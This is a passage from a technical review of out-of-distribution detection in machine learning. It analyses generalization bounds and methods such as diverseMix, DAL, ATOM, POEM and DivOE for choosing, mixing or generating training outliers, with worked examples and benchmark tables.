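R_m = E[ max over h of (1/m) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i) ],

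where E averages over the inputs and the coin tosses. A class with a single detector has R_m = 0, because that detector agrees with half the labels on average. A class that can match any labels has R_m = 1. For two different inputs and detectors that reject everything above a cut-off, R_m is 0.75. The class can match three of the four possible labelings exactly, and on the remaining one it gets one label right and one wrong. When the VC dimension d is finite, R_m is at most √(2d·ln(em/d)/m), which is 0.06 for d = 2 and m = 10,000.

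The proof uses a triangle inequality: two detectors can disagree only on inputs where at least one of them disagrees with a third. The test error of h is therefore at most its disagreement with h* on test inputs plus the test error of h*. The proof then replaces test inputs with training inputs, where the disagreement between h and h* is at most the sum of their training errors. This replacement adds at most the difference between the two densities, summed over the inputs where h and h* disagree. Comparing h and h* through a fitting detector bounds this difference by T(h) plus D plus the disagreement between the fitting detector and h* on training inputs. The fitting detector and h* both make as few training errors as the class allows, so their disagreement there is small and goes into β. Finally, a standard result replaces the expected training error with the observed one, which adds R_m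 and the term with δ.

### Detectors that accept an interval

Suppose inputs are single numbers and each detector accepts one interval and rejects everything else. P_in is uniform on [0,1] and P_aux is uniform on [2,3]. The detector that accepts [−10,1.5] makes no training errors, because its interval contains [0,1] and avoids [2,3]. If half of all test inputs are outliers and those outliers lie on [−3,−2], the detector accepts all of them and so misclassifies half of the test inputs.

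Adding training outliers on [−3,−2] rules out this detector, because the left end of the interval must now lie between −2 and 0. But the right end can still lie anywhere between 1 and 2, so the interval [−1,1.5] fits all the training data and accepts every test outlier on [1.2,1.4]. The table gives D for each case. A detector that accepts everything has an error of 0.5.

| Test outliers | D, training outliers on [2,3] | D, training outliers on [2,3] and [−3,−2] |
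|---|---|---|
| [2,3] | 0 | 0 |
| [−3,−2] | 0.5 | 0 |
| [1.2,1.4] | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training outliers just outside both ends of [0,1] would rule out all these failures, which is why some methods choose outliers near the boundary. This works because each detector in the class accepts only one interval. A detector that could accept two separate intervals could reject the outliers just outside [0,1] and still accept everything on [5,6].

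In this example, the theorem adds nothing for detectors that fit. The detector that accepts exactly [0,1] makes no errors, so β is zero and disagreeing with h* is the same as making an error. D is then the largest test error of any detector that fits. The theorem bounds the error of such a detector by D plus some positive terms, which already holds by the definition of D.

Neural networks are far more flexible than intervals. To show that h* is a fitting detector, Yao and colleagues assume a class of networks that can approximate any function. Such a class contains a detector that rejects the region where training outliers occur and accepts everything else. D is then π times the share of test outliers outside that region, so the penalty depends only on coverage. If half of the inputs are outliers and the region contains 60% of test outliers, D is 0.2. However, a class this flexible can match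 any random labels, so R_m is 1 for every sample size and the bound on the error is above 1.

### From the bound to more diverse outliers

Yao and colleagues call one outlier set more diverse than another if it contains all the classes in the other set and some new ones. Adding classes can only remove detectors from the fitting set, since a detector must now handle more training outliers. D is a maximum over that set, so it cannot rise. By Theorem 2, the upper bound on the error is therefore no larger with more diverse outliers, provided that training succeeds equally well in both cases.

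A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error, because training returns only one of the detectors that fit. Suppose half of the test outliers lie on [−3,−2] and half on [1.2,1.4]. With training outliers on [2,3], D is 0.5, but training might return the detector [−0.1,1.1], which makes no errors. Adding training outliers on [−3,−2] halves D to 0.25. If training now returns [−1,1.5], which also fits, the actual error rises from 0 to 0.25. Real training may seldom go wrong this way, but the theorem does not rule it out, so the claim that diversity helps needs support from experiments.

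The simplest of these experiments uses points in a plane. The in-distribution data come from three Gaussians, one per class, and the training outliers come from a mixture of Gaussians placed away from them, with one component per outlier class. A network trained on 10 outlier classes detected only some outliers and overfitted to the ones it had seen, while one trained on 1,000 classes did better. In two dimensions, a thousand components can fill much of the space around the in-distribution data, so adding classes increases both the variety of the outliers and how much of that space they cover.

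Yao and colleagues tested the effects of the number and variety of training outliers separately on CIFAR-100. The outliers were random crops from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When they kept all the classes but cut the number of images in steps to 10%, or about 128,000, performance stayed relatively stable. When they held the number at 10% and cut the classes in steps from 1,000 to 100, all the methods they compared got significantly worse. This is good evidence that 128,000 varied outliers are more useful than the same number from fewer classes. It doesn't show whether variety itself matters or whether having more classes just makes it more likely that some resemble the test outliers.

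### Mixing training outliers

Collecting new classes is expensive, so Yao and colleagues create new outliers from existing ones. Their method, diverseMix, adapts mixup, which averages two training images pixel by pixel. It combines outliers x₁ and x₂ into w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, with w drawn at random. Ordinary mixup treats the two images alike, but diverseMix gives more weight on average to the image with the higher score, which the network is currently more likely to accept. In the CIFAR experiments, the average weights are the softmax of the two scores after each is divided by 10, so scores of 12 and 2 give average weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

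Mixing has theoretical support because the set of all possible mixtures contains the original outliers and more, so Theorem 2 applies. The paper assumes that a suitable mixture of two outliers from different classes belongs to neither class, which leaves open whether the mixture is still an outlier. In the interval example, averaging an outlier from [2,3] with one from [−3,−2] gives a number between −0.5 and 0.5. Half of these averages fall inside [0,1], so the detector would learn to reject in-distribution inputs. The average of two photographs is much less likely to look like a CIFAR image, which may be why the problem does not show up in practice. Mixing also can't produce anything outside the range of the original outliers, so if they all lie on [2,3], their mixtures do too.

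In these 2024 experiments, diverseMix clearly reduced FPR95, averaged over six test sets:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 5.4% | 16.3% |
| Ordinary mixup | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| diverseMix | 1.9% | 8.5% |

Mixing alone accounts for about two fifths of the gain on CIFAR-10 and almost half of it on CIFAR-100, and favouring high-scoring outliers accounts for the rest. The results were weaker on ImageNet-200, where the training outliers came from ImageNet's other 800 classes. For far outliers, diverseMix lowered FPR95 from 55.0% with outlier exposure (OE) to 48.6%. For near outliers, it did slightly worse than OE (59.8% against 59.1%). A plain classifier trained without outliers reached 54.5% on the far ones, so OE did not help there.

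Interpreting such gains requires knowing the baseline's error rate, which varies between experiments. For CIFAR-100, OE accepted 19.5% of outliers in this comparison but 54.8% of far outliers in the 2026 tests by Wan and colleagues, which used other training outliers, test sets and networks.

### The Wasserstein distance

The sets in the theorem of Yao and colleagues either contain a region or they don't, so a test outlier just beyond the training outliers counts the same as one very far away. Wang and colleagues (2023) use a measure that takes distance into account. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one into the other:

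W(P, P′) = min over pairings of E[c(x, x′)],

where x follows P, x′ follows P′, and c is the distance between two inputs. Turning the uniform distribution on [2,3] into the one on [−3,−2] means moving everything by 5, so W is 5. To turn it into the uniform distribution on [1.2,1.4], the cheapest plan moves 2 to 1.2 and 3 to 1.4, with an average distance of 1.2. Measures based on density ratios are less suitable, because the distributions within a finite distance of P_aux then have no probability where P_aux has none.

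The bound concerns the OE loss instead of the share of errors. Wang and colleagues measure the outlier loss by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from uniform, which is 0 for a uniform prediction and 1.85 for a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of nine others. Suppose moving an input by a distance c never changes the outlier loss by more than C·c. The constant C is called a Lipschitz constant. Then, for a classifier trained with OE,

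test loss ≤ lowest possible training loss + λ·C·W(P_out, P_aux) + terms that shrink like 1/√n and 1/√m,

for n in-distribution inputs and m training outliers. The penalty follows from pairing each test outlier with a training outlier according to the cheapest plan. Each pair's losses differ by at most C times the distance between them, and these distances average W.

C cannot be small for a classifier that separates the training data. Suppose the classifier in the interval example is confident at 1, with a loss of 1.85, and uniform at 2. Its loss changes by 1.85 over a distance of 1, so C is at least 1.85. For test outliers on [1.2,1.4], C·W is at least 2.2, which exceeds the loss of 1.85 from treating every outlier as a typical in-distribution input. The bound is therefore uninformative when test outliers are farther from the training outliers than the in-distribution data are.

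The distance can also exaggerate the difficulty. N(2,1) and N(4,1) are 2 apart, but when P_in is N(0,1), they share the same best detector at every false-alarm limit. The transfer exponent of Kalan and Kpotufe avoids this because it compares detectors' miss rates rather than the distributions.

### Training against the worst nearby distribution

To reduce the penalty, Wang and colleagues replace P_aux in the objective with the worst distribution within a radius r of it. Their method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), minimises

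L(r) = in-distribution loss + λ · (largest outlier loss over all P′ with W(P′, P_aux) ≤ r).

For the classifier trained this way, Theorem 3 gives

test loss ≤ lowest possible L(r) + λ·C·max{W(P_out, P_aux) − r, 0} + sampling terms.

If P_out lies within radius r of P_aux, its loss is at most the worst loss within that radius, so there is no penalty. Otherwise, the proof mixes P_out and P_aux so that the mixture lies exactly r from P_aux. For example, if the distance W is 1.2 and r is 0.3, the mixture is 25% test outliers and 75% training outliers. The mixture lies W − r from P_out, so the loss on P_out exceeds the loss on the mixture by at most C·(W − r).

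Wang and colleagues describe the choice of r as a trade-off, because increasing r lowers the penalty but can raise the lowest possible L(r). By one of their lemmas, increasing r by a small amount s raises the lowest L(r) by at most λ·C·s, while the penalty falls by exactly λ·C·s as long as P_out is outside the radius. The sum of the lowest L(r) and the penalty therefore does not rise as r increases to W(P_out, P_aux). Beyond that point, the penalty is zero and the lowest L(r) cannot fall. Apart from the sampling terms, the best radius for the guarantee is the distance between the training and test outliers, which the detector's builder doesn't know.

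Even with the right radius, the guarantee can be useless. In the interval example, P_in is 2 away from P_aux and the test outliers on [−3,−2] are 5 away. Any radius large enough to include those outliers also includes P_in, so the objective requires both confident and uniform predictions on the same inputs. Some conflict can remain at a smaller radius. The distribution that is 60% P_in and 40% P_aux lies 1.2 from P_aux, as far away as the test outliers on [1.2,1.4]. If we count errors instead of loss and set λ = 1, no detector can keep the sum of its false-alarm rate and worst-case miss rate below 0.6 at this radius, compared with a sum of 1 for a detector that accepts everything.

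Searching over all distributions within a radius looks impossible, but a duality theorem turns it into a search over individual inputs. The largest loss equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γ·r + average over training outliers x of max over x′ of [loss(x′) − γ·c(x′, x)] }.

Each training outlier moves to the point that maximizes the loss minus a penalty of γ per unit of distance, and γ is adjusted so that the average move is about r. DAL moves the network's internal features instead of pixels, in ten gradient steps, and then trains the classifier on the moved features. The radius in the experiments is therefore a distance between features, which change as the network trains, while the theorem uses a fixed distance between inputs.

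Wang and colleagues tried five values of r from 0.01 to 100 and chose r = 10 for both CIFAR datasets. They tuned on held-out in-distribution data and held-out training outliers. They could therefore detect a radius that disrupts training, but not how far away P_out is, because the held-out outliers come from P_aux. They also found that training could fail at r = 100 if the gradient steps were large.

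In 2023, with 80 Million Tiny Images as training outliers, DAL improved on OE by two points for CIFAR-10 (average FPR95 of 2.7% against 4.7%) and by much more for CIFAR-100:

| Test outliers for CIFAR-100 | OE | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 47% | 19% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 16% | 16% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 48% | 26% |
| Textures | 50% | 38% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 54% | 49% |
| Average | 43% | 30% |

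The gain ranges from zero on LSUN to 27 points on house numbers. In a harder test, with CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers for CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 29% to 25%. This pattern fits the idea that DAL helps when the test outliers lie near the moved training outliers. But nobody measured those distances, so other explanations remain possible. For example, training on harder outliers could improve the classifier wherever the test outliers lie.

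### Widening coverage by perturbing the model

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *W-DOE*, extend an earlier method of theirs that produced harder outliers by changing the network's weights instead of the images. Suppose one layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix M. Replacing M with M(I + sA), where I is the identity matrix, A is some other matrix and s is a small number, has the same effect as leaving M alone and transforming the input:

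M(I + sA) z = M [(I + sA) z].

If M is the number 2 and the perturbation raises it by 10%, the layer gives an outlier at 2.5 the output it previously gave one at 2.75. Training the perturbed network on the original outliers therefore resembles training the original network on transformed ones, without generating any images. The paper extends the argument to every layer of a ReLU network, though some steps are approximations. It proves that the transformed outliers follow a different distribution when the perturbation matrices have positive eigenvalues and the weight matrices have non-zero determinants. This distribution need not be closer to P_out. For example, stretching the training outliers on [2,3] by 10% moves them to [2.2,3.3], which is farther from test outliers on [1.2,1.4].

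W-DOE searches for a worst-case perturbation and applies it to a whole batch of outliers, which saves computation. In the earlier method this search had no limit, and training could become unstable. W-DOE subtracts a penalty for how far the perturbation moves the outliers' features. Wang and colleagues fix the penalty weight γ (at 4 for CIFAR) instead of a radius, so the experiments do not determine how large the covered region is.

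The objective also replaces the worst outlier loss with the worst regret, which is the loss minus the lowest loss any network could reach on the same outliers. This is meant to avoid wasting effort on outliers that may be too hard for any network to fit. But the paper defines this lowest loss on outliers alone. A network that predicts uniformly for every input has zero outlier loss on any distribution, so if the class includes such a network, regret equals loss. The implementation still differs from ordinary worst-case training, because it estimates regret by how quickly the loss changes when all the logits are scaled up or down.

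The guarantee for W-DOE has the same form as DAL's, with a penalty proportional to max{W(P_out, P_aux) − r, 0}. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is much tighter than the bound for OE. But the OE bound limits the excess over the lowest possible training loss, while the W-DOE bound limits the excess over the lowest possible worst-case objective, which grows with r, so a smaller excess over this higher baseline does not by itself mean a lower test loss.

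In the 2025 experiments, W-DOE lowered average FPR95 relative to OE by 8.33% for CIFAR-10, 20.27% for CIFAR-100 and 24.55% for ImageNet. If these are percentage points, as in the group's 2023 paper, OE must have done considerably worse for CIFAR-10 than in that paper, where its FPR95 was only 4.67%. The 2025 experiments used different test sets and a different score, and took their training outliers from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, instead of the far larger and more varied 80 Million Tiny Images.

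## Selecting training outliers close to the in-distribution data

DAL and W-DOE change the training outliers. A simpler option is to choose which unmodified outliers to train on. Hendrycks and colleagues drew outliers at random from a huge pool of web images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *ATOM* that random draws waste most of the training, because a classifier soon rejects the typical pool image and learns little more from it.

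If a CIFAR-10 classifier has a background class for outliers, training on an outlier raises its background logit with a strength of 1 minus the background probability the classifier already assigns it. That strength is 0.01 for a teapot image with a background probability of 0.99, and 0.5, or fifty times as large, for a van image with a background probability of 0.5. When Chen and colleagues trained on random outliers for 30 epochs and then scored 400,000 pool images, most already had a background probability close to 1.

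Outliers near the in-distribution data also give more information about where the detector's boundary should be. However, detectors that can accept several separate regions need distant outliers too, as with the intervals.

### Keeping hard outliers but not the hardest

At the start of each epoch, ATOM draws 400,000 images from the pool and sorts them by background probability, from lowest (hardest) to highest. It skips the first fraction q of the list and trains on the next 100,000 images. For CIFAR-10, q is 0.125, so ATOM skips the 50,000 hardest images. For CIFAR-100, q is 0.5.

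The skipped images are the ones most likely to be in-distribution. The pool is 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contains near-copies of CIFAR photographs after exact duplicates are removed. Training on these near-copies as outliers would teach the detector to reject CIFAR-like inputs. ATOM scores a new sample from the pool every epoch, so if the network starts to accept a kind of outlier, that kind ranks higher again.

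ATOM also trains against deliberate manipulation by changing half of the selected images by up to 8/255 of the pixel range, in the direction that most lowers the background probability. The table gives the 2020 results as average FPR95 over six sets of test outliers, with one run per method. "Attacked" means the researchers altered the test outliers in the same way.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked |
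|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure (OE), random outliers | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100.0% |
| Altered outliers, random | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| Unaltered outliers, selected | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 100.0% |
| ATOM (altered and selected) | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in selection, which lowered FPR95 by 1 point on CIFAR-10 and by 19 points on CIFAR-100. *RODEO* (2024) also found that, for attacked inputs, outliers resembling the in-distribution images helped much more than distant ones.

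The gain depends on q. On CIFAR-100, training on the hardest images (q = 0) gave 44.4%, q = 0.125 gave 26.9%, and q = 0.75 gave 38.6%. Chen and colleagues used held-out images from the pool to choose q = 0.5, which gave 32.3%. Changing the pool mattered about as much as selecting from it. With ImageNet-RC, a pool of small crops from ImageNet, the CIFAR-100 figure fell to 15.5%, and the best q was 0 because few of the crops resemble CIFAR images.

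### The Gaussian model behind ATOM

To explain why selection helps, Chen and colleagues analyse a model in which P_in is a Gaussian N(μ, σ²I) in d dimensions, where d is the number of input coordinates, not the VC dimension. With σ = 1 and d = 10,000, nearly all in-distribution inputs lie at almost the same distance from μ, 100 on average with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

Test outliers can follow any distribution that puts at most a small probability ε_τ within √d + γ of μ, plus a margin for an attacker's changes. The separation γ is the width of the gap outside the in-distribution shell. With γ = d^(1/8), which is 3.2 here, almost all test outliers lie more than 103.2 from μ. Each detector accepts the points inside a ball. If the ball is centred on μ with radius √d + γ, the detector has a false-alarm rate of at most exp(−cγ²) for some constant c and misses at most a fraction ε_τ of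 the outliers.

The learner doesn't know μ. If it places the ball's centre 5 units away from μ, outliers in that direction at distance 103.2 from μ are only 98.2 from the centre, so they fall inside the ball. The average of n in-distribution inputs misses μ by about √(d/n), and this error must be no larger than about γ. Without outliers, the learner therefore needs about d/γ² in-distribution inputs, which is d^(3/4) for this γ. For d = 10,000 that is 1,000, ignoring constants.

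The auxiliary pool is a mixture:

- A share ν consists of informative outliers. They lie on a sphere around μ of radius σ_o√d, with σ_o > σ, and their density is at least η times that of a uniform distribution on the sphere.
- Another share ν consists of in-distribution inputs that ended up in the pool.
- The remaining 1 − 2ν are easy outliers from a very wide Gaussian.

If ν is 0.1, one pool item in ten is informative. The learner first estimates the centre from in-distribution data alone, then keeps only pool items whose distance from the estimate is close to the sphere's radius. This removes most of the in-distribution inputs and easy outliers. The learner then searches near the estimate for a new centre around which a ball slightly smaller than the sphere contains as few of the remaining items as possible. A ball of that size around the true centre μ contains none of the informative outliers.

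Chen and colleagues prove that with suitable settings this procedure does as well as the ball centred on μ, with a false-alarm rate of at most exp(−cγ²) and a miss rate of at most ε_τ for every allowed outlier distribution. It needs only about d/γ⁴ in-distribution inputs, which is √d for γ = d^(1/8). In the example, 100 inputs suffice instead of 1,000. The first estimate from those 100 inputs is about 10 units from μ, and the procedure uses the outliers to correct it.

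### What the saving costs

The theorem also has a condition on the pool, which must contain at least

exp(Cγ⁴)/(ν²η²) · log(dσ/δ)

items, where δ is the permitted probability of failure and C is a sufficiently large constant. For γ = d^(1/8), γ⁴ is √d, so the pool grows like exp(C√d). With d = 10,000 and C = 1, that is e^100, or more than 10^43 outliers, to save 900 in-distribution inputs.

The saving is a factor of γ², but it is guaranteed only when γ⁴ is at most about the natural logarithm of the pool size. For a pool of 80 million images, with C = 1 and the other factors ignored, γ⁴ can be about 18, so the guaranteed saving is at most about fourfold. The condition is sufficient, and nobody has shown that it is necessary, but no pool of realistic size would guarantee the tenfold saving in the example.

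The exponential term comes from the last step. A ball around a wrong centre contains only a cap of the sphere, and in high dimensions very few points of a sphere lie far out in any one direction, so the learner needs enough outliers for some to fall in that cap.

If the informative outliers are spread evenly over the sphere, the learner can skip the search and average the selected outliers, because their mean is μ. The pool then needs about d/(ν²γ²) items, or 100,000 in the example with ν = 0.1. A pool of that size is practical, but the method assumes that the outliers surround the in-distribution data symmetrically. There is no reason to expect photographs of teapots and vans to average out to the center of CIFAR-10.

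Closeness also matters less in the proof than in the argument for selection. The theorem requires the sphere's radius to exceed √d + Cγ², or 110 for C = 1, while test outliers begin at about 103. In the lemma behind the theorem, the exponent is Cγ⁴σ²/σ_o², so doubling the sphere's radius divides the exponent by four and makes the condition easier to meet, though it also reduces the strength of attack that the lemma covers. For the averaging version, closer outliers are better, since doubling the radius requires four times as many outliers. In both versions, the outliers are useful because they lie at one distance from μ in every direction. The guarantee extends to test outliers that the pool doesn't cover only because every detector in the class is a ball.

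### Sampling the boundary

ATOM ranks outliers by the network's current scores, which can misplace the boundary. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) therefore samples a boundary from a range of plausible ones. If the data so far fit one boundary that runs near vans and another that runs near garden sheds, selecting outliers with a single best estimate may miss both vans and sheds. Sampling a new boundary each epoch makes it possible to select both over the course of training.

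POEM computes a number w·φ(x) from the network's features φ(x), positive for outliers and negative for in-distribution inputs, so the boundary is where it equals zero. Bayesian linear regression, with target values of 3 for outliers and −3 for in-distribution inputs, produces a Gaussian distribution over the weights w instead of a single estimate. This is the posterior. Each epoch has four steps:

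1. Draw one w from the posterior.
2. Score 400,000 pool images and keep the 50,000 for which |w·φ(x)| is smallest.
3. Train the network for one epoch with the energy loss on these images and the in-distribution data.
4. Update the posterior with the features from the last four epochs.

POEM has no need for q, because an image that looks clearly in-distribution is also far from zero.

In the 2022 tests, with ImageNet-RC as the pool, POEM had an average FPR95 of 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 15.1% on CIFAR-100. The energy loss with random outliers gave 4.6% and 19.3%, and ATOM's selection without altered images gave 4.4% and 20.0%. Using three times as many random outliers lowered the CIFAR-100 figure only to 19.2%. Halving the pool raised POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 2.5% to 4.2%, which removed most of its advantage over random outliers. Ming and colleagues call POEM insensitive to pool size because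 its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell only from 99.40% to 99.29%.

### The complexity argument for POEM

Ming and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two Gaussians, P_in = N(μ, σ²I) and P_aux = N(−μ, σ²I). Test outliers follow P_aux, so coverage is complete and the only issue is sample size. The detector accepts x if θ·x is positive, where θ is half the difference between the average of n in-distribution inputs and the average of n outliers. Both of its error rates equal the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

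μ·θ / (σ‖θ‖).

Suppose the selected outliers lie close to the boundary, so that the log of their likelihood ratio has an average size of at most ε. The theorem then gives a lower bound on this expression, with the numerator

‖μ‖² − σ^(1/2)‖μ‖^(3/2) − σ²ε/2.

A smaller ε raises the bound and so lowers the guaranteed error. Ming and colleagues conclude that outliers near the boundary make learning more efficient.

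However, the theorem compares outliers near the boundary with outliers slightly farther from it, not with random ones. The in-distribution average contributes about ‖μ‖² to the numerator. Random outliers, which centre on −μ, add about another ‖μ‖², while outliers on the boundary add almost nothing. The same proof therefore gives a bound about twice as large for random outliers as for outliers on the boundary.

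Computing the errors directly gives the same ranking. If ‖μ‖ = 3σ and the dimension is ten times n, the detector makes about 0.8% errors with random outliers and 4.7% with outliers on the boundary. Selection halves the signal in θ but leaves the noise in the other directions unchanged. Finding such outliers also takes many draws from P_aux. About one draw in 650 is within ε = 1 of the boundary when ‖μ‖ = 3σ, and about one in three million when ‖μ‖ = 5σ.

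A neural network doesn't learn by averaging, and it may benefit from hard examples in ways this detector can't. The case for POEM's selection therefore depends on its experiments.

### Outliers that the pool lacks

Selection can only choose from the outliers already in the pool. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, object that earlier methods assume a pool large and representative enough to cover the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Collecting such a pool is hard because nobody knows beforehand which images lie near that boundary. For example, if trucks are an in-distribution class and the pool holds only teapots and furniture, even the hardest image in the pool may be far from the truck images.

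The DivOE method makes new outliers from the available ones. For a fraction of each batch, it repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the OE loss, which makes the network more confident that the image belongs to one of its classes. After each step, it caps the total change to each pixel at a fixed amount. The network then trains on the altered images and the rest of the batch. DivOE alters images to cover a wider range of outliers, whereas ATOM does so in much the same way to resist attacks.

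In the 2023 tests, which fine-tuned an already trained classifier, DivOE lowered average FPR95 relative to OE from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10, from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.9% to 60.1% on ImageNet. Adding DivOE to POEM lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 17.8% to 15.2%. Altering the whole batch could do worse than altering part of it, and allowing very large changes brought performance back to that of plain OE. Zhu and colleagues also adapt POEM's theorem to DivOE, but like the original, their version contains no comparison with random outliers.

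Altered images stay close to the originals. Zhu and colleagues report that even a large change does not turn an outlier into an in-distribution image, so the labels stay correct. For the same reason, DivOE can make a teapot resemble a truck to the network but cannot turn it into a pickup. Whether the resemblance helps with real pickups depends on the features the network uses.

### Later tests of selection

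Other researchers have retested POEM against random outliers, using the same energy loss for both. *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used two outlier pools, ImageNet-RC and the much smaller TI-300K. The table gives average FPR95. The pools, test sets and training schedules differ between papers, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | In-distribution data | Random outliers | POEM's selection |
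|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Ming and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-100 | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2023, ImageNet-RC | CIFAR-100 | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2023, TI-300K | CIFAR-100 | 37.7% | 55.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 18.2% | 17.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-100 | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | ImageNet | 66.9% | 67.8% |

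Selection helped by two to four points with ImageNet-RC, made little difference in fine-tuning, and hurt performance a lot with TI-300K. With TI-300K, POEM also lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 63.4%, from 75.6% for a plain classifier, possibly because the selected outliers were too similar to the CIFAR-100 classes.

Jiang and colleagues suggest another reason why choosing by difficulty can fail. When they sorted TI-300K into six clusters of similar images, picking the hardest outliers took almost twice as many from one cluster as from another. Their method, DOS, groups each batch of candidates into clusters and takes the hardest image from each. It reached 24.4% with TI-300K and 3.2% with ImageNet-RC, the best result with each pool.

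More recent papers raise doubts about training outliers in general. *BootOOD* (2025) warns that even carefully chosen outliers may not capture the fine distinctions needed to detect test outliers close to the training classes, and that accommodating outliers can reduce the classifier's accuracy. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on outliers from another dataset tend to learn incidental differences between the datasets, as the network that relied on resizing traces did. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that little research in its field examines how the choice of outliers affects detection.

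Training on outliers can also fail to improve detection of test data far from the in-distribution data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE on natural photographs. Detection improved on most test sets but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look nothing like either set of photographs. Selecting only the photographs most similar to CIFAR-10 would not have brought the training outliers any closer to those digits.

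## Generated outliers spread over the whole input space

Selected or altered outliers come from a pool and stay close to what it contains, but generated outliers need no pool. If every input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, the builder can draw each number uniformly at random, so the outlier may fall anywhere in the space. P_aux is then uniform, with density 1 at every possible input, so every test outlier falls where P_aux has positive density. The builder trains a binary classifier to tell in-distribution data from this noise.

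### Training against noise and estimating density

A discriminator trained against P_aux has the Bayes-optimal output p_in/(p_in + λ·p_aux), the score s1. With p_aux(x) = 1, this becomes

p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ) = 1 − λ / (p_in(x) + λ),

which rises strictly with p_in(x) for any λ above zero. The optimal discriminator therefore ranks inputs exactly as the in-distribution density does. This is Lemma 3 of Bitterwolf and colleagues.

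They take the lemma as a reason why density scores fail on images. A classifier can tell CIFAR-10 photographs from noise using only the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. Photographs of pickup trucks share that property, so there is no reason to expect the classifier to reject them.

In 2022, they compared such a discriminator with two generative models fitted to CIFAR-10, a PixelCNN++ and a variational autoencoder (VAE), using the models' densities as scores. The table gives AUROC, and its last column is the average over house numbers, CIFAR-100 and five other sets of outliers.

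| Score | Uniform noise | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average without uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ density | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| VAE density | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Discriminator against noise | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

All three scores separate CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly, but their averages over the other seven sets are close to chance. Results on single sets vary widely. On classroom photographs, for example, the PixelCNN++ density reaches an AUROC of 0.89 and the discriminator only 0.35. By the lemma, the three scores should rank inputs the same way, but on house numbers their AUROCs range from 0.07 to 0.71. At most one of them can be close to the true density, so the experiment doesn't show how well the true density would do.

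The training loss helps explain the disagreement. Suppose λ is 1 and the density is 10^50 at one photograph and 10^100 at another. The optimal outputs are then 1 − 10^−50 and 1 − 10^−100. A network that outputs 1 − 10^−10 for both has a loss of about 10^−10 on each, so putting them in the right order would barely reduce the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that the discriminator's loss fell to nearly zero within a few epochs.

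### How little noise falls near the data

Suppose the in-distribution data fill a cube of side 0.5 in the middle of the d-dimensional unit cube. Only the noise samples just outside the data, say within a surrounding cube of side 0.55, show where the data end. If the noise is uniform over the unit cube, a fraction 0.55^d − 0.5^d of the samples falls there.

| Dimensions | Share of noise just outside the data | Samples needed to expect one there |
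|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 0.16% | about 640 |
| 20 | 0.0005% | about 180,000 |
| 100 | 10^−26 | about 10^26 |

A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions. Selecting outliers near the boundary, as ATOM and POEM do, cannot help when the noise sample contains none.

The boundary can then end up almost anywhere between the data and the noise. In 100 dimensions, a detector that accepts a central cube of side 0.87 accepts only about one noise sample in a million, but that cube has about 10^24 times the volume of the data's cube. The share of noise that a detector accepts estimates the volume it accepts, so training against noise resembles the rule of Fang and colleagues that accepts the smallest volume containing the data. But a million noise samples are too few to distinguish a volume of 10^−7 from one of 10^−30.

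### Adding noise to a few known outliers

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, use noise to supplement the training data. They assume that the person building the detector has in-distribution data and a small labeled sample of one kind of outlier, and expects other kinds once the detector is in use. They call this setting semi-supervised anomaly detection, a name that other researchers use for a clean sample plus an unlabeled mixture.

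In their model, the best detector accepts x when p_in(x)/h(x) is at least some threshold, where h is a density that represents the outliers. With no outlier data, h = 1 and the detector thresholds the in-distribution density, p_in. With known outliers, h could be their density, p_known, but Lau and colleagues identify two problems with this choice.

The first concerns regions where in-distribution inputs are rare and known outliers are even rarer. If the known outliers are patients with high blood pressure, the ratio p_in/p_known is high for a patient with unusually low blood pressure, so the detector accepts the reading as normal.

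Noise corrects this but has a drawback, as a version of the earlier Gaussian example shows. Let P_in be N(0,1), the known outliers N(2,1), the noise uniform between −10 and 10, and the false-alarm limit 5%.

| Training outliers | Inputs rejected | N(2,1) outliers detected | N(−2,1) outliers detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | above 1.64 | 64% | 0.01% |
| Half known, half noise | above 1.68 or below −2.67 | 62% | 25% |
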